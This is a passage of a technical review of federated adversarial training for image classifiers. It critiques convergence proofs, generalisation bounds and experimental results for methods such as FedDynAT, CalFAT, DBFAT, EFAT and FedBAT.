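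It is harder to judge how badly the assumptions about the loss fail. A network's loss is not concave in its input. The PL condition is more plausible. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times around the same image, the final losses were close together, as they would be if every local maximum were nearly global. But the condition also requires a large gradient wherever the loss is far from its maximum. Cross-entropy can violate this badly, since its gradient can vanish when the model is extremely confident in a correct answer. The constant μ, which appears squared in the denominator of the bounds, would then be tiny or zero. PGD also moves by the sign of the gradient, while the theorems assume steps along the gradient itself.

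Client sampling is another gap, though not a serious one in the convex setting. Li and colleagues show that choosing K clients at random in each round adds at most $4E^2\varsigma^2/K$ to B. For E = 5 and K = 10, this is 10ς², compared with 128ς² from drift. The 2026 analysis of local perturbations requires all clients to take part in every round. A client that sits out for several rounds returns with a perturbation computed for an old model, which, according to the paper, would probably break its argument. Zhang and colleagues' larger experiments with FAT used only ten of 100 clients per round. PGD's fresh starts prevented stale perturbations in those runs, but the theorem does not cover fresh starts.

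## What has been proved for neural networks, in training and on unseen data?

The theory of federated adversarial training (FAT) for neural networks covers much less than the experiments do. In *Federated Adversarial Learning*, Li, Song and Yang (2023) state that a wide enough two-layer network can reach an adversarial training loss close to zero, regardless of how the data are divided among clients. The required width is far greater than that of any real network, and the proof in the 2022 preprint has a gap. Ding and colleagues derive upper bounds on how much the robust loss on unseen data can exceed the robust loss in training. These bounds grow as training continues and can't show which method generalises best.

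### A convergence theorem for wide networks

The theorem is about a network with a single hidden layer of H neurons:

$$f_U(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{H} a_r\,\max(0,\;U_r\cdot x+b_r)$$

Neuron r multiplies the input by its weights $U_r$, adds a bias $b_r$, and passes on the result if it is positive. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, weighted by $a_r$. Clients train only the hidden weights U, while the biases and output weights keep their random starting values. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1. The loss must be convex in the network's output, must be zero when the output equals the label, and must never change by more than the output does. Absolute error meets these conditions, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, doesn't.

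Every input is scaled to length 1. The attacker can be any procedure that moves an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε and keeps its length at 1, so the theorem also covers attacks that don't find the worst perturbation. The limit ε applies to the size of the whole change, not to the largest change in any one pixel.

Any two training inputs must also be at least δ apart, with δ greater than 2ε. Otherwise an attacker could move two inputs with different labels to the same point. The formal definition of this separation covers only pairs on different clients, but the proof uses every pair. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data are distributed among clients, so each client could hold a single class.

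Under these conditions, for any target ν between 0 and 1, if H and the number of rounds T are large enough, the training loss is very probably at most ν in at least one round, though not necessarily the last.

The theorem allows any number of local steps E, but its averaging rule differs from that of plain FAT, in which the server replaces the old model with the average of the clients' models. In the theorem, the server moves only a small fraction of the way toward that average, and this fraction shrinks as the number of examples grows or the target error falls.

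### How the proof works

The proof first looks for a robust solution near the random starting weights. Take the function

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, g(x_i\cdot x)$$

where n is the total number of training examples and g is a polynomial. For inputs of length 1, the inner product $x_i\cdot x$ equals $1-\|x_i-x\|^2/2$. A perturbed copy of $x_i$ therefore has an inner product with $x_i$ of at least $1-\varepsilon^2/2$. A perturbed copy of any other training input is still at least δ − ε away from $x_i$, so its inner product is at most $1-(\delta-\varepsilon)^2/2$. The gap between the two values is δ(δ − 2ε)/2. If g is close to 1 above the gap and close to 0 below it, f* gives roughly the right label for every perturbed training input.

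Li, Song and Yang measure separation by γ, which is at most δ(δ − 2ε). When γ is small, g has to rise steeply, which takes a polynomial of high degree. The proof allows a degree of up to 24 ln(48n/ν)/γ, or about 20,400 for n = 50,000, ν = 0.1 and γ = 0.02.

A wide network can approximate f* without moving any neuron's weights far from their starting values. The distance is at most $R/H^{2/3}$, where R is a polynomial in $(n/\nu)^{1/\gamma}$, so each neuron has to move less when the network has more of them.

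Next, the proof replaces the real network with a linearised one, in which each neuron keeps the on or off state it had at the start for a given input. The linearised network's output is linear in U, so its loss is convex in U. If no neuron's weights have moved further than $R/H^{2/3}$ from their starting values, the outputs of the two networks differ by at most order $R^2/H^{1/6}$ on any input. Both this bound and the existence of a nearby solution come from earlier work on centralised adversarial training.

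The federated part of the proof consists of two gradient comparisons. The first bounds the difference between the average of the clients' updates and the gradient at the server's model, summed over all neurons, by order $H^{2/3}$. The second bounds the difference between the gradients of the real and linearised networks by order $nH^{13/24}$, because at most about $nH^{7/8}$ neurons are likely to have switched on or off.

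The last step uses online gradient descent, a method for losses that change from round to round. The losses change here because the attacker responds to the new weights. Let U* be the robust solution, −v the direction in which the server moves, and η its step size. Then

$$2\eta\, v\cdot(U^t-U^*)=\|U^t-U^*\|^2-\|U^{t+1}-U^*\|^2+\eta^2\|v\|^2$$

Since the linearised loss is convex, the left-hand side bounds how much higher the loss is at $U^t$ than at U*, up to the errors in the two gradient comparisons. Summing over all rounds cancels every distance except the first and the last. The average loss over T rounds is then at most the robust loss of U* plus ν, so the loss in the best round is also within this bound.

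### A gap in the 2022 proof

In the 2022 preprint's proof, the existence result gives a solution in which neurons have moved by up to $R/H^{2/3}$, but the convergence result requires one in which they have moved by at most $R/H^{3/4}$.

A solution within the shorter distance generally can't fit the data. Each output weight is at most $1/H^{1/3}$, so moving H neurons by $R/H^{3/4}$ each can change the output by at most

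$$H\cdot\frac{1}{H^{1/3}}\cdot\frac{R}{H^{3/4}}=\frac{R}{H^{1/12}}$$

The convergence result also requires H to be at least of order $(R/\nu)^{12}$, which makes this change no larger than about ν. The supposed solution therefore has almost the same outputs as the untrained network. The longer distance lets the output change by as much as R, which is enough to fit the labels. But the error from the first gradient comparison is then of order $H^{2/3}\cdot R/H^{2/3}=R$, and R is at least 1. A network that always outputs zero already has a loss of at most 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

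The first comparison is the weak point, because it doesn't show that the clients' average update resembles the true gradient. Each neuron's gradient has length at most $1/H^{1/3}$, so the total difference between any two gradients, even unrelated ones, is at most of order $H^{2/3}$. With E = 1, the average update equals the true gradient, so the problem doesn't arise. With more steps, the client step size of 1/E lets a neuron move by up to $1/H^{1/3}$ in a round, although its initial weights are only of order $1/H^{1/2}$, so most neurons could switch on or off during that round.

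Much smaller client steps would probably fix the proof, since few neurons would then switch on or off. But they would also keep the clients' models almost identical between averagings, so the repaired theorem might have little bearing on client drift.

The lack of an IID assumption is also less informative than it seems, because the theorem makes the network wide enough to fit every client's perturbed data. The clients therefore already share a solution, and the gap between their separate minimisers and the global one nearly vanishes. Skew is harmful when no available model suits every client, and the width condition rules out that case.

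### Which loss the theorem bounds

Even with a complete proof, the theorem would not always bound the robust loss of the averaged model. Li, Song and Yang define the loss in their theorem as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i} \ell\big(f_U(A(f_k,x_{k,i},y_{k,i})),\,y_{k,i}\big)$$

where A is the attacker and $f_k$ is client k's network. The attacker computes each perturbation against $f_k$, but the loss is that of the global network $f_U$. This is a transfer attack, so the loss can be lower than under an attack on $f_U$ itself. The two agree if the clients attack the server's model before taking any local steps and find the exact worst case.

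These losses can be far apart, as in the earlier example with one weight and two clients. With ε = 0.5, the clients train to 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25. The worst-case inputs are 0.5 and 1.5 for client 1 at w = 2, and 1.5 and 2.5 for client 2 at w = 0.5, with each pair tied. If both attacks return 1.5, the averaged model's loss on those examples is 0.195, but its true robust loss is 1.602. The theorem doesn't cover this model, but the example shows that even with perfect attacks on the clients' models, the averaged model's loss on the resulting examples can be far below its robust loss.

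### How wide the network would have to be

The required width and number of rounds are polynomials in $(n/\nu)^{1/\gamma}$. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, γ is at most 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02, so the exponent 1/γ is at least 50. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10's training set (n = 50,000) and ν = 0.1, $(n/\nu)^{1/\gamma}$ is at least 500,000⁵⁰, or about 10²⁸⁵, and the required width and number of rounds are larger still.

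The theorem would be impractical even with better-separated data. The definition limits δ to less than ½, so γ is always below ¼ and the exponent is always above 4, and even 500,000⁴ is about 6 × 10²². The second gradient comparison also requires H to exceed n⁸, because only then is $nH^{7/8}$ smaller than H. For 50,000 examples, n⁸ is about 4 × 10³⁷.

Li, Song and Yang recognise part of this problem. The convergence half of their proof needs a width of order $1/\nu^{12}$, which means 10²⁴ neurons for ν = 0.01, and they call this "impossible to achieve". They suggest that the power could fall from twelve to about three if the robust solution were even closer to the starting weights. That would worsen the mismatch between the two halves of the proof, because a closer solution can change the network's outputs even less.

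Their small experiment tests how separation affects convergence. They generated two-dimensional points from Gaussian clusters, flipped 5% of the labels, and divided 800 training points evenly among four clients. They varied the separation by multiplying the coordinates by 2.5, 1.5 or 0.85. The network had 128 hidden neurons, and clients trained against PGD with a radius of 0.0314. Adversarial training converged on the two more widely spread datasets with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but the most compressed one needed half that rate to avoid diverging. Ordinary FedAvg converged at around round 40 on all three.

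The result fits the idea that adversarial training is more sensitive to separation than ordinary training. But it only weakly supports the theorem. Even on the most spread-out dataset, 800 points from such clusters almost certainly include pairs closer than 2ε, so the theorem's main assumption probably fails in all three cases. The even split also leaves the non-IID claim untested.

For practical networks, later work tends to assume the hard part of a convergence proof. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) proposes a form of FAT for radar images. It describes direct analysis of its full objective as intractable, so it assumes that a simpler substitute for the objective is "gradient-dominant", which is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition applied to the model's weights instead of the attacker's variable. This assumption rules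 out saddle points and poor local minima, which a convergence proof for neural networks would have to handle.

### Stability and unseen data

A low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness on new images. Ding and colleagues bound the generalisation error, which is the average robust loss on new data from the clients' distributions minus the average robust loss on the clients' training data. Their bound uses on-average stability, which measures how much the trained model depends on a single example.

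Let S be all the clients' training data. Make a second dataset S′ by replacing one example on one client with a new example z′ from the same client's distribution. Train a model on each dataset. If ℓ is the robust loss on one example and A(S) the model trained on S, the algorithm is b-stable on average when

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(A(S);z')-\ell(A(S');z')\big|\le b$$

for every choice of client and replaced example. The first model has never seen z′, while the second trained on it. The difference between their losses on z′ therefore measures the advantage of having seen an example in training. Averaged over the examples, this advantage is the generalisation error, which is therefore at most b.

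Ding and colleagues bound b by comparing the two training runs step by step. A client with $n_k$ examples draws the replaced example with probability $1/n_k$ at each step. When it does, the two runs take different gradient steps, and the server's averaging divides the resulting difference by K. Otherwise both runs use the same example, and for a smooth loss the distance between them grows only slightly.

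The robust loss has kinks, so the runs can separate even on identical data. In the one-weight example, the slope jumps by 2 at the kink at w = 2, so two almost identical models on opposite sides of it will be about 0.2 apart after one step with a learning rate of 0.1. Ding and colleagues consider three ways to deal with these kinks.

- **Surrogate smoothing** uses the robust loss itself, so with an exact attack the method is simply plain FAT. The proof allows the gradient to jump by an amount proportional to ε.
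- **Randomised smoothing** averages the robust loss over small random changes to the weights. Clients estimate this average from Q noisy copies of the model, each of which requires its own attack.
- **Over-parameterised smoothing** uses a wide two-layer network with a smooth activation function. Ding and colleagues argue that its robust loss is smooth without further changes.

For plain averaging, they prove that the generalisation error is at most the sum of the terms in each row, up to constants:

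| Smoothing | Smoothing error | Convergence term | Heterogeneity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | $\varepsilon T\log T$ | $\frac{T\sqrt{\Delta\log T}}{K n_{\min}}$ | $\frac{(\varepsilon+1)D\,T\log T}{K n_{\min}}$ |
| Randomised | $\frac{T^{1/4}\log T}{\sqrt Q}$ | $\frac{T^{3/4}\sqrt{\Delta}}{K n_{\min}}$ | $\frac{T((\varepsilon+1)D)^{1/3}}{K n_{\min}}$ |
| Over-parameterised | none | $\frac{T^{1/2}\sqrt{\Delta}}{K n_{\min}}$ | $\frac{T(\varepsilon^2\sqrt H+1)D}{K n_{\min}}$ |

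Here $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest client's dataset, Δ is the initial loss minus the best possible loss, and H is the network's width. D is the largest of the clients' $D_k$ values from the earlier gradient-difference lemma, and it can be large even with IID clients.

The bounds increase with the number of rounds, the radius and heterogeneity, though the first two terms for randomised smoothing don't depend on the radius. Most terms shrink as clients get more data, but the smoothing errors in the first two rows do not. With unlimited data, training and test loss should be almost equal, so the smoothing errors reflect slack in the proof. They can also be large: for T = 100 and ε = 8/255, εT log T is about 14 before constants, whereas random guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3.

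Leaving the smoothing error out of the last row isn't justified. The supporting lemma bounds the curvature of the loss only at a fixed perturbed input, and the one-weight example showed that such a bound doesn't make the robust loss smooth. Widening the network doesn't remove this problem.

The bounds are also of little use for predicting the effect of the number of local steps, E. Ding and colleagues drop the terms that involve E because they are of lower order. In their example, the dropped term falls as E grows, since their step size shrinks as 1/E. Shah and colleagues found the opposite pattern in experiments with fifty rounds, where more local epochs lowered robust accuracy.

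### Why the bounds don't rank the methods

Ding and colleagues conclude that randomised smoothing is the most effective of the three at reducing generalisation error. They rank over-parameterisation last because their theorem requires H to grow at least as fast as T², which makes the final term of its bound grow as T² too. But a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error, since the bound for the other method may be looser.

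The advantage of randomised smoothing over surrogate smoothing comes largely from the choice of step size. In the surrogate proof, the distance between the two runs grows by a factor of at most $e^{1/(t+1)}$ in round t, and multiplying these factors over T rounds gives about T. The proof for randomised smoothing uses steps four times smaller relative to the smoothness constant, so the factor is $e^{1/(4(t+1))}$ and the product is about $T^{1/4}$.

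If the surrogate method also took steps four times smaller, its smoothing error would fall to order $\varepsilon T^{1/4}\log T$. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than $T^{1/4}\log T/\sqrt Q$ when ε = 8/255 and Q = 5, so the ranking on this term would reverse. Smaller steps improve stability because they change the model less, but they can leave it undertrained.

The bounds for slack weighting, in which the server gives more weight to clients with low adversarial loss, have a different problem. Ding and colleagues divide the convergence and heterogeneity terms by

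$$1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2\hat K}{K}$$

where $\hat K$ is the number of favoured clients and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the server favours them. To get this factor, they double the upper bound for a disfavoured client and subtract the upper bound for a favoured one. That step is invalid, because subtracting one upper bound from another needn't give an upper bound.

The resulting formula is correct only when the replaced example belongs to a disfavoured client. If the server favours one fifth of the clients with α = 0.5, each disfavoured client has 0.71 times its normal influence and each favoured client has 2.14 times. The model therefore becomes less sensitive to examples on most clients but more sensitive to examples on the favoured clients. If the clients are otherwise alike, the average sensitivity stays the same, so the argument doesn't show that slack weighting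 improves generalisation.

### What the experiments add

Ding and colleagues tested the methods on SVHN and CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD and three local epochs per round. They measured the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. The gap widened with a larger radius and more skew, and narrowed with more clients. Randomised smoothing had the smallest gap of the three methods, and slack weighting narrowed it further when α was suitable.

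The smoothing methods were tested on different networks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The surrogate and randomised methods used a network with six convolutional layers, while the over-parameterised method used a compressed version with three. The smaller network is neither two-layer nor especially wide, so it is a poor test of the theorem about over-parameterised networks. With Q = 5 and ten attack steps, randomised smoothing takes about 55 forward and backward passes per update instead of 11. Ding and colleagues found that a larger Q reduced the gap, but they recommend at most five because of the extra computation.

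The benefit of adding clients doesn't follow from the bounds either. Dividing a fixed dataset equally among more clients leaves each with fewer examples, so $Kn_{\min}$ stays about the same. Ding and colleagues suggest that more clients spread out the effect of heterogeneity. Alternatively, clients with less data may produce a global model that fits the training set less well, which would narrow the gap between training and test performance without improving robustness.

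## How can local training be changed so that the clients' updates agree?

Fairly clear evidence supports two changes to local training. The first is to have clients train for fewer local epochs as the rounds go on, which can match the accuracy of averaging after every epoch in as little as an eighth of the rounds. The second is to correct each client's loss for its own class proportions, which raises natural accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 by almost 18 percentage points but accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. Other methods use guidance from the global model, perturbed images from other clients, or small trainable modules. Some of these methods gain about as much on IID data, so their gains may not come from making the clients' updates agree.

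### Fewer local epochs, and a penalty for drifting

Since many local epochs speed up training at first but reduce robustness later, Shah and colleagues designed FedDynAT to start with $E_0$ local epochs per round and multiply the number by a factor γ below 1 every q rounds:

$$E_t = E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/q\rfloor}\quad\text{(rounded to a whole number)}$$

One experiment used $E_0$ = 50, γ = 0.5 and q = 5. Clients start at 50 epochs per round, and this number halves every five rounds, rounded up, until it reaches one after 30 rounds. Over 50 rounds the schedule totals 525 local epochs, compared with 2,500 for a fixed E of 50, so it also leaves less time for overfitting.

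FedDynAT combines the schedule with a penalty, which Shah and colleagues call FedCurvAT when they use it alone. Client k minimises

$$\rho_k(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{j\neq k}(\theta-\theta_j)^\top \mathrm{diag}(I_j)\,(\theta-\theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ denotes client j's weights at the end of the previous round, and $I_j$ is the diagonal of its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly client j's predictions depend on each weight. The term penalizes client k for changing weights that strongly affect the other clients' predictions, but lets it freely change weights that have little effect on them.

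The earlier example with one weight and two clients shows why this helps. Without an attack, plain averaging after full local training gives 1.25 instead of the global minimiser, 0.8, because it ignores the clients' curvatures of 1 and 4. The penalty brings these curvatures into local training, since the Fisher information equals the curvature for this squared loss. With λ = ½, the clients settle at 0.857 and 0.571, and their average is 0.714, which reduces the error from 0.45 to 0.09. Some error remains because each client is pulled towards the other's last weights, which are no longer the other's minimiser.

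The penalty helped most where clients trained longest between averagings. With ten clients, 50 local epochs and NIN on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after 50 rounds was 30.7% with the penalty and 21.7% without it. On VGG-9 in the same setting, the penalty added only 0.2 points (28.7% against 28.5%). Its weight λ also needs tuning. With two clients and 20 local epochs, Shah and colleagues chose λ = 5 for both CIFAR-10 networks and 0.01 for EMNIST, and they raised λ as the number of local epochs or clients grew.

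The schedule contributed more than the penalty with five clients, and about the same with ten:

| Robust accuracy of NIN after 50 rounds (%) | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT, fixed E | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| Penalty only (FedCurvAT) | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| Schedule only | 34.8 | 30.0 |
| Both (FedDynAT) | 35.3 | 32.5 |

This comparison slightly favors the new methods. For the methods with a fixed E, Shah and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 20 epochs and reported the run with the best natural accuracy, which may not be the most robust run. With five clients and 100 rounds, plain FAT reached 35.0%, and FedDynAT's lead shrank to 0.9 points.

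FedDynAT's main benefit is speed. With five clients it reached 66.8% natural and 35.9% robust accuracy on NIN in 100 rounds, nearly matching what plain FAT with E = 1 reached after 800. On VGG-9 it took 50 rounds instead of 300. The penalty offsets part of this reduction in rounds because each client has to upload its Fisher values as well as its weights, which doubles the message. Expanding the square shows that the server can send the sums of $I_j$ and $I_j\theta_j$ instead of every client's values, so each client downloads three vectors instead of one. The schedule alone reached 66.8% natural and 35.0% robust accuracy in 100 rounds without making the messages larger.

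### Correcting for class proportions

The penalty holds clients together without removing the reason they move apart. With label skew, one reason is that ordinary training gives them different things to learn. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, start from Bayes' rule:

$$p_k(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p_k(y)}{\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p_k(c)}$$

This definition of label skew assumes that images of a given class look the same on every client, so $p(x\mid y)$ has no index $k$ and only the class proportions $p_k(y)$ differ. But a classifier trained with cross-entropy learns $p_k(y\mid x)$, which differs between clients whenever their class proportions do.

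The solution is to let the network learn only the part that clients share. Let $f^y(x)$, the network's raw score for class y, stand for $\log p(x\mid y)$, and let $\pi_k^y$ be the share of class y in client k's data, plus a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Substituting both into Bayes' rule gives a softmax over $f^y(x)+\log\pi_k^y$. Client k therefore minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(f^{y}(\tilde x)+\log\pi_k^{y}\big)}{\sum_c\exp\!\big(f^{c}(\tilde x)+\log\pi_k^{c}\big)}$$

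on its perturbed images $\tilde x$. The clients add the log-prior only during training. The global model classifies from f alone, as if all classes were equally common. This suits CIFAR-10's balanced test set, but where some classes are rarer in use, one would have to add the true proportions back.

Suppose client 1 holds 90% cats and 10% dogs, and client 2 the reverse. A certain image is three times as likely among cats as among dogs. On client 1 the odds of a cat are 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, or 96%. On client 2 they are 3 × 1/9 = 1 to 3, or 25%. Both answers are right for the client's own data, yet the two models disagree about the image. With the correction, client 1 has to satisfy

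$$f^{\text{cat}}-f^{\text{dog}}+\log 9=\log 27$$

so its score difference is log 3. Client 2 has −log 9 on the left and −log 3 on the right, which also gives log 3. Both models now put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%.

The correction changes training from the first step. Suppose client 1 has 90 cat images and 10 dog images, and the network gives both classes equal scores. In ordinary training, each cat pushes the score difference up by 0.5 and each dog pushes it down by 0.5, so the net push is 45 − 5 = 40 towards "cat". With the correction, the predicted probability of "cat" starts at 90%, so each cat pushes by only 0.1 and each dog by 0.9. The pushes total 9 in each direction and cancel. In ordinary training, a client with no images of some class also pushes that class's score down at every step, and the correction prevents this.

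### What the two propositions prove

Chen and colleagues measure disagreement by the sample variance of the clients' weights,

$$s^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K\|\theta_k-\bar\theta\|^2$$

Their first proposition is that if each client fits its own $p_k(y\mid x)$ by maximum likelihood, $s^2$ almost surely converges to a positive constant as the clients' datasets grow. The second is that $s^2$ converges to zero if the clients use the corrected model. Both assume label skew as defined above, which requires the class-conditional distributions to be identical across clients. If one hospital's scanner produces darker images than another's, these distributions differ and the correction can't make the clients agree.

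The propositions explain the idea well but prove little about neural networks. The proofs assume there is a single correct set of weights to converge to, but a neural network has many equivalent sets. They also assume that clients fit unlimited data perfectly, rather than training for one epoch before averaging.

Adversarial training adds another problem, because clients train on perturbed images, which may differ between clients even if the clean images of a class look the same. CalFAT perturbs each image to maximise the divergence between the model's corrected outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. Those outputs contain $\log\pi_k$, so two clients with identical weights but different class proportions can perturb the same image differently.

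### More accurate, but hardly more robust

Chen and colleagues tested CalFAT with five clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, one local epoch per round and 150 rounds. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, they found:

| Accuracy (%) | Natural | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT | 46.96 | 26.74 | 24.38 | 22.47 |
| CalFAT | 64.69 | 31.12 | 24.69 | 22.91 |

CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one. With 20 steps, the same number as PGD, it removed almost all of the gain. The apparent 4.4-point improvement under PGD-20 therefore depends mostly on the loss that PGD maximises. Of the images that plain FAT classifies correctly, 48% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 35% for CalFAT. The correction lets the model classify many more images correctly, but hardly any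 of these additional correct answers withstand a strong attack.

That is still a useful result, since natural accuracy improved without any loss of robustness. On IID data, plain FAT reached 75.89% natural accuracy and 42.16% accuracy under PGD-20. CalFAT recovers about 60% of the natural accuracy lost to skew, but under 30% of the lost PGD-20 accuracy. Much of the loss in robustness must therefore come from something other than biased class proportions, such as differences between the clients' attacks or overfitting to the few images of rare classes.

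The AutoAttack figures are uncertain. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, two of Chen and colleagues' tables give CalFAT almost the same natural accuracy (61.00% and 61.03%) but AutoAttack accuracies of 25.66% and 20.35%. The higher figure exceeds the 23.55% accuracy under CW, which would be surprising for an ensemble of strong attacks. A five-point difference between tables makes a gain of 0.4 points hard to interpret. On ResNet-18 the PGD-20 gain was much larger, from 30.04% to 47.85%, but there is no AutoAttack result to check it against.

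Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that the correction makes clients agree. They gave five clients the same well-trained model, let each train for one epoch on its own data, and tested them on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The clients' natural accuracy ranged from 15% to 29% with GAIRAT, an adversarial training method that weights examples by how close they are to being misclassified, and from 57% to 61% with CalFAT. One of the GAIRAT clients scored zero on six classes.

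### Guidance from the global model

The server's model has learned indirectly from every client, so a client can use it as a teacher. Zhang and colleagues do this in DBFAT, whose local loss for image i is

$$r_i\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_k(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_k(\tilde x_i)\,\|\,f_{\text{global}}(x_i)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The second term pulls the local model's prediction on the perturbed image towards the server model's prediction on the clean image. This limits drift in the outputs, whereas FedCurvAT limits drift in the weights. It takes an extra forward pass but no extra communication, because clients already have the server's model.

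The weight $r_i$ is meant to favour images near the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. If PGD needs $d_i$ steps before the model misclassifies image i, then

$$r_i = 1-\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where the sum runs over the batch. This formula hardly distinguishes between images. Take a batch of 64 in which half the images fail after one step and half take ten. The sum is 352, so the weights are 0.997 and 0.972, a difference of less than 3%.

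It is therefore odd that removing the weights lowered accuracy more in Zhang and colleagues' ablation than removing the guidance. On skewed CIFAR-10, removing the weights cut natural accuracy from 52.16% to 48.44% and average robust accuracy from 27.80% to 25.89%. Removing the guidance cut them to 51.04% and 26.84%. Random variation between runs may account for some of this difference, unless the batches were very small or the code differs from the formula.

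In the main comparison on skewed CIFAR-10, DBFAT reached 52.24% natural and 21.20% AutoAttack accuracy. Plain FAT reached 15.27% and 8.63%, but it nearly collapsed in that experiment, so AVMixup is a fairer baseline. AVMixup, a centralised defence that softens labels and that clients can run locally without any guidance, reached 48.23% and 19.43%. DBFAT is also sensitive to β. On MNIST, raising β from 1.5 to 2 cut average robust accuracy from 53.22% to 34.24%.

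### Attacks made on other clients' models

If clients drift because each trains on attacks against its own model, they should drift less when they also train on attacks against other models. EFAT, the ensemble method of Luo and colleagues, comes close to testing this. The server gives each client part of a labelled public dataset, which the client perturbs against its own model and shares with the other clients. Each client then trains on its unperturbed private images and on everyone's perturbed public images.

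Luo and colleagues tested the clients' models with perturbations computed on other models. The most informative control perturbs a client's own public images but leaves those from other clients clean. When each client held 10% of the public data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transferred PGD-20 attacks was:

| Accuracy (%) by Dirichlet parameter | 100 (near IID) | 1 | 0.01 (extreme skew) |
|---|---|---|---|
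| Other clients' images left clean | 62.45 | 62.12 | 62.12 |
| Other clients' images perturbed (EFAT) | 68.35 | 68.25 | 68.43 |
| Gain | 5.90 | 6.13 | 6.31 |

The gain is almost the same on the left and the right, but it should be much larger on the right if it came from repairing drift caused by skewed data. EFAT also trains on more perturbed images than the control, which could explain a constant gain. The choice of test could also explain it, because training on attacks from other models directly prepares a model for transferred attacks.

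This doesn't rule out that self-made attacks cause drift. Skew did no visible damage in this experiment even without EFAT, so there was little drift damage to repair, and nobody attacked the models directly. Results on five sets of digit images, where clients' images differ in appearance, are no clearer. EFAT raised mean accuracy under transferred attacks from 63.1% to 77.0%, but sharing the public images unperturbed already gave 73.2%.

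### Hybrid training with self-distillation

More recent methods combine several of these ideas. *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2024) proposes FedBAT, in which each client minimises a weighted sum of its clean and adversarial losses. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial loss has seven times the weight of the clean loss. Each client also randomly crops or rotates its clean images and averages their internal features within each class. The server averages these class features across clients, and a further loss term pulls the features of perturbed images towards the shared average for their class.

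With five clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 10% of CIFAR-10, FedBAT raised natural accuracy from 43.28% to 45.98% and AutoAttack accuracy from 20.24% to 20.70%. The gains were larger on Fashion-MNIST, where natural accuracy rose from 68.00% to 73.40% and AutoAttack accuracy from 45.04% to 50.28%. On IID CIFAR-10, FedBAT gained 2.5 points of natural accuracy and 0.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy, about as much as on skewed data, so the benefit there probably comes more from the mixed loss and the regularisation than from agreement between clients.

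Qiao and colleagues also retested CalFAT and DBFAT in the same skewed setting, and neither helped much. CalFAT reached 43.94% natural and 20.28% AutoAttack accuracy, and DBFAT reached 44.34% and 19.84%. This is only weak evidence against the two methods, because skew did little harm in this setup. Plain FAT lost only 0.4 points of natural accuracy and no robust accuracy between IID and skewed data. The small number of images was probably the bigger problem.

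### A proximal term and a filter on the input

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives equal weight to clean and adversarial loss and adds FedProx's proximal term, $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^t\|^2$, which penalizes drift from the global model $\theta^t$. Each client also learns an input filter that uses singular value decomposition to split an image into patterns of different strengths, then rescales them with a learned mask. The filter is meant to weaken patterns that attacks exploit.

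On skewed CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most damaging of four transferred attacks rose from 45.14% to 49.89% for VGG-11 and from 45.68% to 54.11% for a wide residual network. Natural accuracy fell by 2.6 points for VGG-11 and rose by 3.0 for the wide residual network. Gains under this attack were larger with skew than without it on CIFAR-10, but smaller on SVHN. The comparisons don't separate the effect of the proximal term from that of the filter. Zhu and colleagues found that FedProx alone changed robust accuracy very little, so most of the gain may come from the filter and the mixed loss. The transferred attacks also don't test an attacker who has the full model and could compute gradients through the filter.

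The paper supports its design with a bound on how differently an attack affects two clients' models. The bound contains the term $\|\sum_c (p_V(c)-p_A(c))\|$, where $p_V$ and $p_A$ are the victim's and attacker's class proportions. Both sets of proportions sum to one, so this term is zero whatever data the clients hold. The error comes from treating the gradient as the same for every class. The experiments are more convincing and show that attacks transfer better between clients with similar models. Agreement could therefore make clients more vulnerable if they keep their own models, since an attack on one would work better on the rest.

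### Sharing adapters and keeping the classifier

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the disagreement by averaging less of the model. Clients start from a large pre-trained vision transformer and freeze its weights. They train a classifier and low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen layers, and send only the adapters to the server. In the cat-and-dog example, the clients' models differ only by a constant that a classifier's bias can absorb. CalFAT removes this constant from training, whereas Lorica lets each client keep it. The drawback is that Lorica produces no complete global model, only a model for each client that suits its own class mix.

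Lorica's local loss has a term that keeps the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images similar, and a penalty for moving the client's adapters away from a mix of the global adapters and those of similar clients. The loss also gives rare classes more weight, using the factor $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^n)$ for a class with n images. With the chosen γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.1005 for 50 images and 0.1000 for 500, so it makes almost no difference unless a class is very rare. Lorica also changes the server's weighting, and in a second phase each client fine-tunes selected layers on clean data.

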